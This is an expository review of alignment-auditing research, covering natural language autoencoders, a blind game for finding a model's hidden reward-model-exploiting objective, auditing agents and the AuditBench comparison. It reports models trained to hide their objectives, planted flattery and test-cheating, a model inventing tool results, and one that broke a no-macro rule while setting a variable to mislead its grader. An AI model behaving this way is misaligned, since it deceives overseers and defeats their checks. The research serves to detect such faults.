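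Šekrst and Geld anticipate the objection that editing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's behaviour. They reply that the edited word pointed the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what this activation does. That seems right, and they propose a practical remedy based on it. Researchers could edit only the part of an explanation that describes the activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, they could use the difference to steer the model and test the claim.

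The best reply to their argument is that training on the score can still make explanations more informative about the model, even though the score can't certify an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. A judge then had to tell from an explanation whether the hint had caused a wrong answer, which the researchers could check by removing the hint and seeing what the model answered. The judge's results improved greatly over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, although the reward measured only reconstruction.

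In the same experiment, however, reconstruction continued to improve after those 100 steps while results on the hint test did not. Explanations also became worse at revealing which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem. A higher FVE is therefore not a reliable sign that an NLA has become better at explaining behaviour.

Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because researchers can construct cases with known answers and measure how often the explanations are right. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. Some explanations of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without an invented result, the judge raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a low error rate on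 Qwen3-8B might not hold for a larger model that is better at concealment. Still, tests like these could give a verbalizer the track record that Šekrst and Geld think it lacks.

Their distinction matters even for the Russian replies, where the investigation succeeded. The faulty data explains why the model had learned to answer some English prompts in Russian, but it doesn't establish that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. A model that represented only the language of its upcoming reply might produce the same explanations. One test would be to instruct the model to answer the same message in English and see whether it still treated the user as a Russian speaker, for example by recommending Russian-language services.

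## A blind search for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how often an interpretability tool leads people to the right conclusion about a model only if they already know what is wrong with the model. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then had four teams who knew nothing about the training try to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the best-performing one found the decisive evidence by searching through the features of a sparse autoencoder.

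### Fifty-two invented biases

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgments and scores each response. A reward model can make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. Another, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, was that they give low scores to responses that tell people to see a doctor.

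Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned about the biases from synthetic documents describing a made-up paper by an Oxford research group. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases and kept the other five as a test. The biases involve subjects as unrelated as chocolate omelettes and medical advice, and all they have in common is that reward models supposedly score them highly. The model also exploited the biases it had not been trained to exploit, and the best explanation is that it was aiming for a high score.

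At first the model's answers readily revealed its objective of getting high scores. That would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its reasons.

### What the teams had to work with

The four teams had different levels of access to the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had spent some time on open-ended investigation, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain what caused it and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

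Auditors found many oddities by talking to the model. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and said this added depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the first words of a secret planning note and let the model continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

These were good clues, but the breakthrough came when teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases there, or ask the model for everything it knew about biases in reward models. The only team that failed had no access to the training data. One failure is weak evidence, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, but it still considers access to the data crucial in this game.

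### From a prompt to a feature to the documents

On the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team ran prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the active features. To see what a feature responded to, they read the training texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, these were passages about biases in reward models, which suggested an explanation for the model's odd behavior. The passages came from the documents that had taught the model the biases, so the team could check this explanation by reading further.

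Someone had to choose a prompt about concerning behaviour and then recognize that, of all the features it activated, the one about reward models might explain the chocolate. The teams knew from the rules of the game that something was wrong with the model, which helped them choose the prompt.

The result astonished the researchers at first, because they seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But the prompt and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so the feature might have connected them only by topic. To test this, the researchers used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. This found the documents just as effectively, so an auditor could have got the same result without looking inside the model.

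Features have a clearer advantage when the auditor starts from a strange response and has no theory about it. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe just finds more recipes. When the researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote such a recipe, they found some about biases in reward models among those about cooking. They switched these features on and off and found that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This is much better evidence than the prompt about concerning behaviours, because it ties a particular response to its hidden cause. This method only works if the dictionary contains a feature for that cause.

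### Agents that can play the game again

People can't play the same auditing game twice because they know the answer after the first time, and there are too few expert auditors to run it with hundreds of teams. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that plays the game instead, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model it was auditing recommends bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed it.

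A single agent tended to fixate on an early idea and won only 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. But four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of winning, would include at least one win 43% of the time. So either the agents tended to fail in the same ways, or correct findings got lost when they were combined. The developers had also used this game while building the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

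Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game in 2026 to test their natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data.

Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training text left out the made-up Oxford paper. This time the researchers trained both tools on generic text, so that neither could simply lead the agent back to the incriminating documents. The percentages here come from Anthropic:

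| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Found the cause in under 3% of runs | Found it in 12% to 15% |
| Early training data only, including the synthetic documents | Search alone worked well | No improvement |
| All training data | Worse than with the early data only | Better than without an NLA |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which the agent could already see in the model's responses, but none for biases in reward models. In a typical success with an NLA, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, generated explanations for activations throughout the response, and found one that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

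The game suits NLAs in one respect, because the auditor needs to identify a theme rather than a specific detail. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA explanations get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the middle of the model, and they trained the NLA on that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the explanation that connects the biases. The NLA's training text didn't include the synthetic documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the rigged model, whose weights those documents had already shaped. A developer could also start from a copy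 of its own model, but an outside auditor would need the weights.

People also decided what counted as finding the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports they graded by hand. The researchers had added a clause to credit evidence from inside the model, which the earlier instructions undervalued. Without this clause, an agent that lacked the training data could hardly succeed, but the change means the success rates aren't directly comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025.

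The agents' assumptions sometimes mattered more than their tools. When they had all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected a fault like this to originate. A person who has read about reward models might make the same mistake, since those are normally used in the later stages. Agents given only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up paper almost immediately, and the NLA was almost a distraction in that case.

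### Fifty-six models and the gap between a tool and its user

All of these results come from one model with one hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to stop the models from revealing it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

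The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
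| Choosing the first words of the response, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Without a second model to write the prompts, they did no better than ordinary conversation, so much of the gain came from trying many different prompts.

Tools that read or change activations helped most with the easier models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A future model that conceals a fault well may resemble the harder models,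 on which hardly anything worked.

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one type of model, which criticized proposals to regulate AI. With conversation alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent could see features for AI governance and criticism of government, it started asking about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. Activation oracles helped it do so in 14, and two of the prompting tools in 15.

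Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. Some agents barely used their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a second model, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled agents. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, and the agents spent their time investigating them.

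Agents could also have the right evidence and fail to see what it meant. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue. But feature labels rarely indicate which experiment to do next, and the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code without checking how the model handled tests.

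Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger investigator might narrow this gap. Human auditors might also use the features better, but *AuditBench* didn't test people. An agent succeeded if at least one of its ten predictions was correct, so the success rates don't show whether it could have picked the right one to report.

### A false flag in Claude Mythos Preview's code

Developers already use these tools to assess models with no known hidden objective. Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell an example from the Claude Mythos Preview system card that shows how a generated explanation can affect the assessment of a single response.

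During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind in its output. If the explanations are right, the model broke an instruction and tried to hide it. Someone reading only the script could think the model had intended to avoid macros and forgot to update the variable.

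The explanations could also make a response look less suspicious. When Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator, the explanations suggested that it hadn't planned to deceive anyone. In the macro case, a sceptic could object that the false variable is itself suspicious enough to make a verbalizer write about deception. One could test this by removing every sign of a grader from the task and checking whether the model still sets the variable.

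Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that system cards tend to use interpretability tools on questions like this one that have no known answer. Most of the examples therefore come with warnings about how far to trust them. Audits of planted faults are supposed to show how much trust the tools deserve, but whether they can depends on how closely planted faults resemble natural ones.

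### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find because a short period of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents, whereas a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more diffuse. How easily auditors find a fault may also depend on how often the model's outputs state it. In an experiment on models with planted gender and race biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's outputs stated its bias and how often an auditor found the bias without interpretability tools.

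Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses and look for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the mistake.

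A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. For Gemma, they changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model and with predictors from two other companies. Several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs or activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

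They attribute this to how planted secrets show up. A model trained to conceal a secret word may represent that word when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of the randomNum mistake was visible in the prompt. A tool's output might include both the parameter names and the mistaken range without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

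The negative result applies only to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow the agent to steer the model or ablate anything, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. In the audit of the rigged model, switching features on and off connected the omelette to the reward model. The conversation may also have contained most of what a capable predictor needed, leaving little for the tools to add.

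They also questioned whether NLAs were necessary in the published investigations of Opus 4.6. They described four behaviours, including the replies in Russian, to two older Claude models whose training data couldn't have included the NLA paper, and asked for possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour and both models. The NLA may still have been useful, because a list of three guesses doesn't show which one is right. But the investigators confirmed the cause of the Russian replies by finding the faulty training data, and they might have looked there without the NLA.

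Developers therefore can't use a success rate on planted faults to work out how often an audit would miss a natural one. An agent that finds 58% of planted behaviours misses 42% of them, but it could miss a much larger share of natural faults. To estimate that share, developers would need a set of natural faults that had been discovered by other means, such as user complaints, and then hidden from the auditors. Even that estimate would probably be too low, because it would leave out the faults that nobody had noticed.
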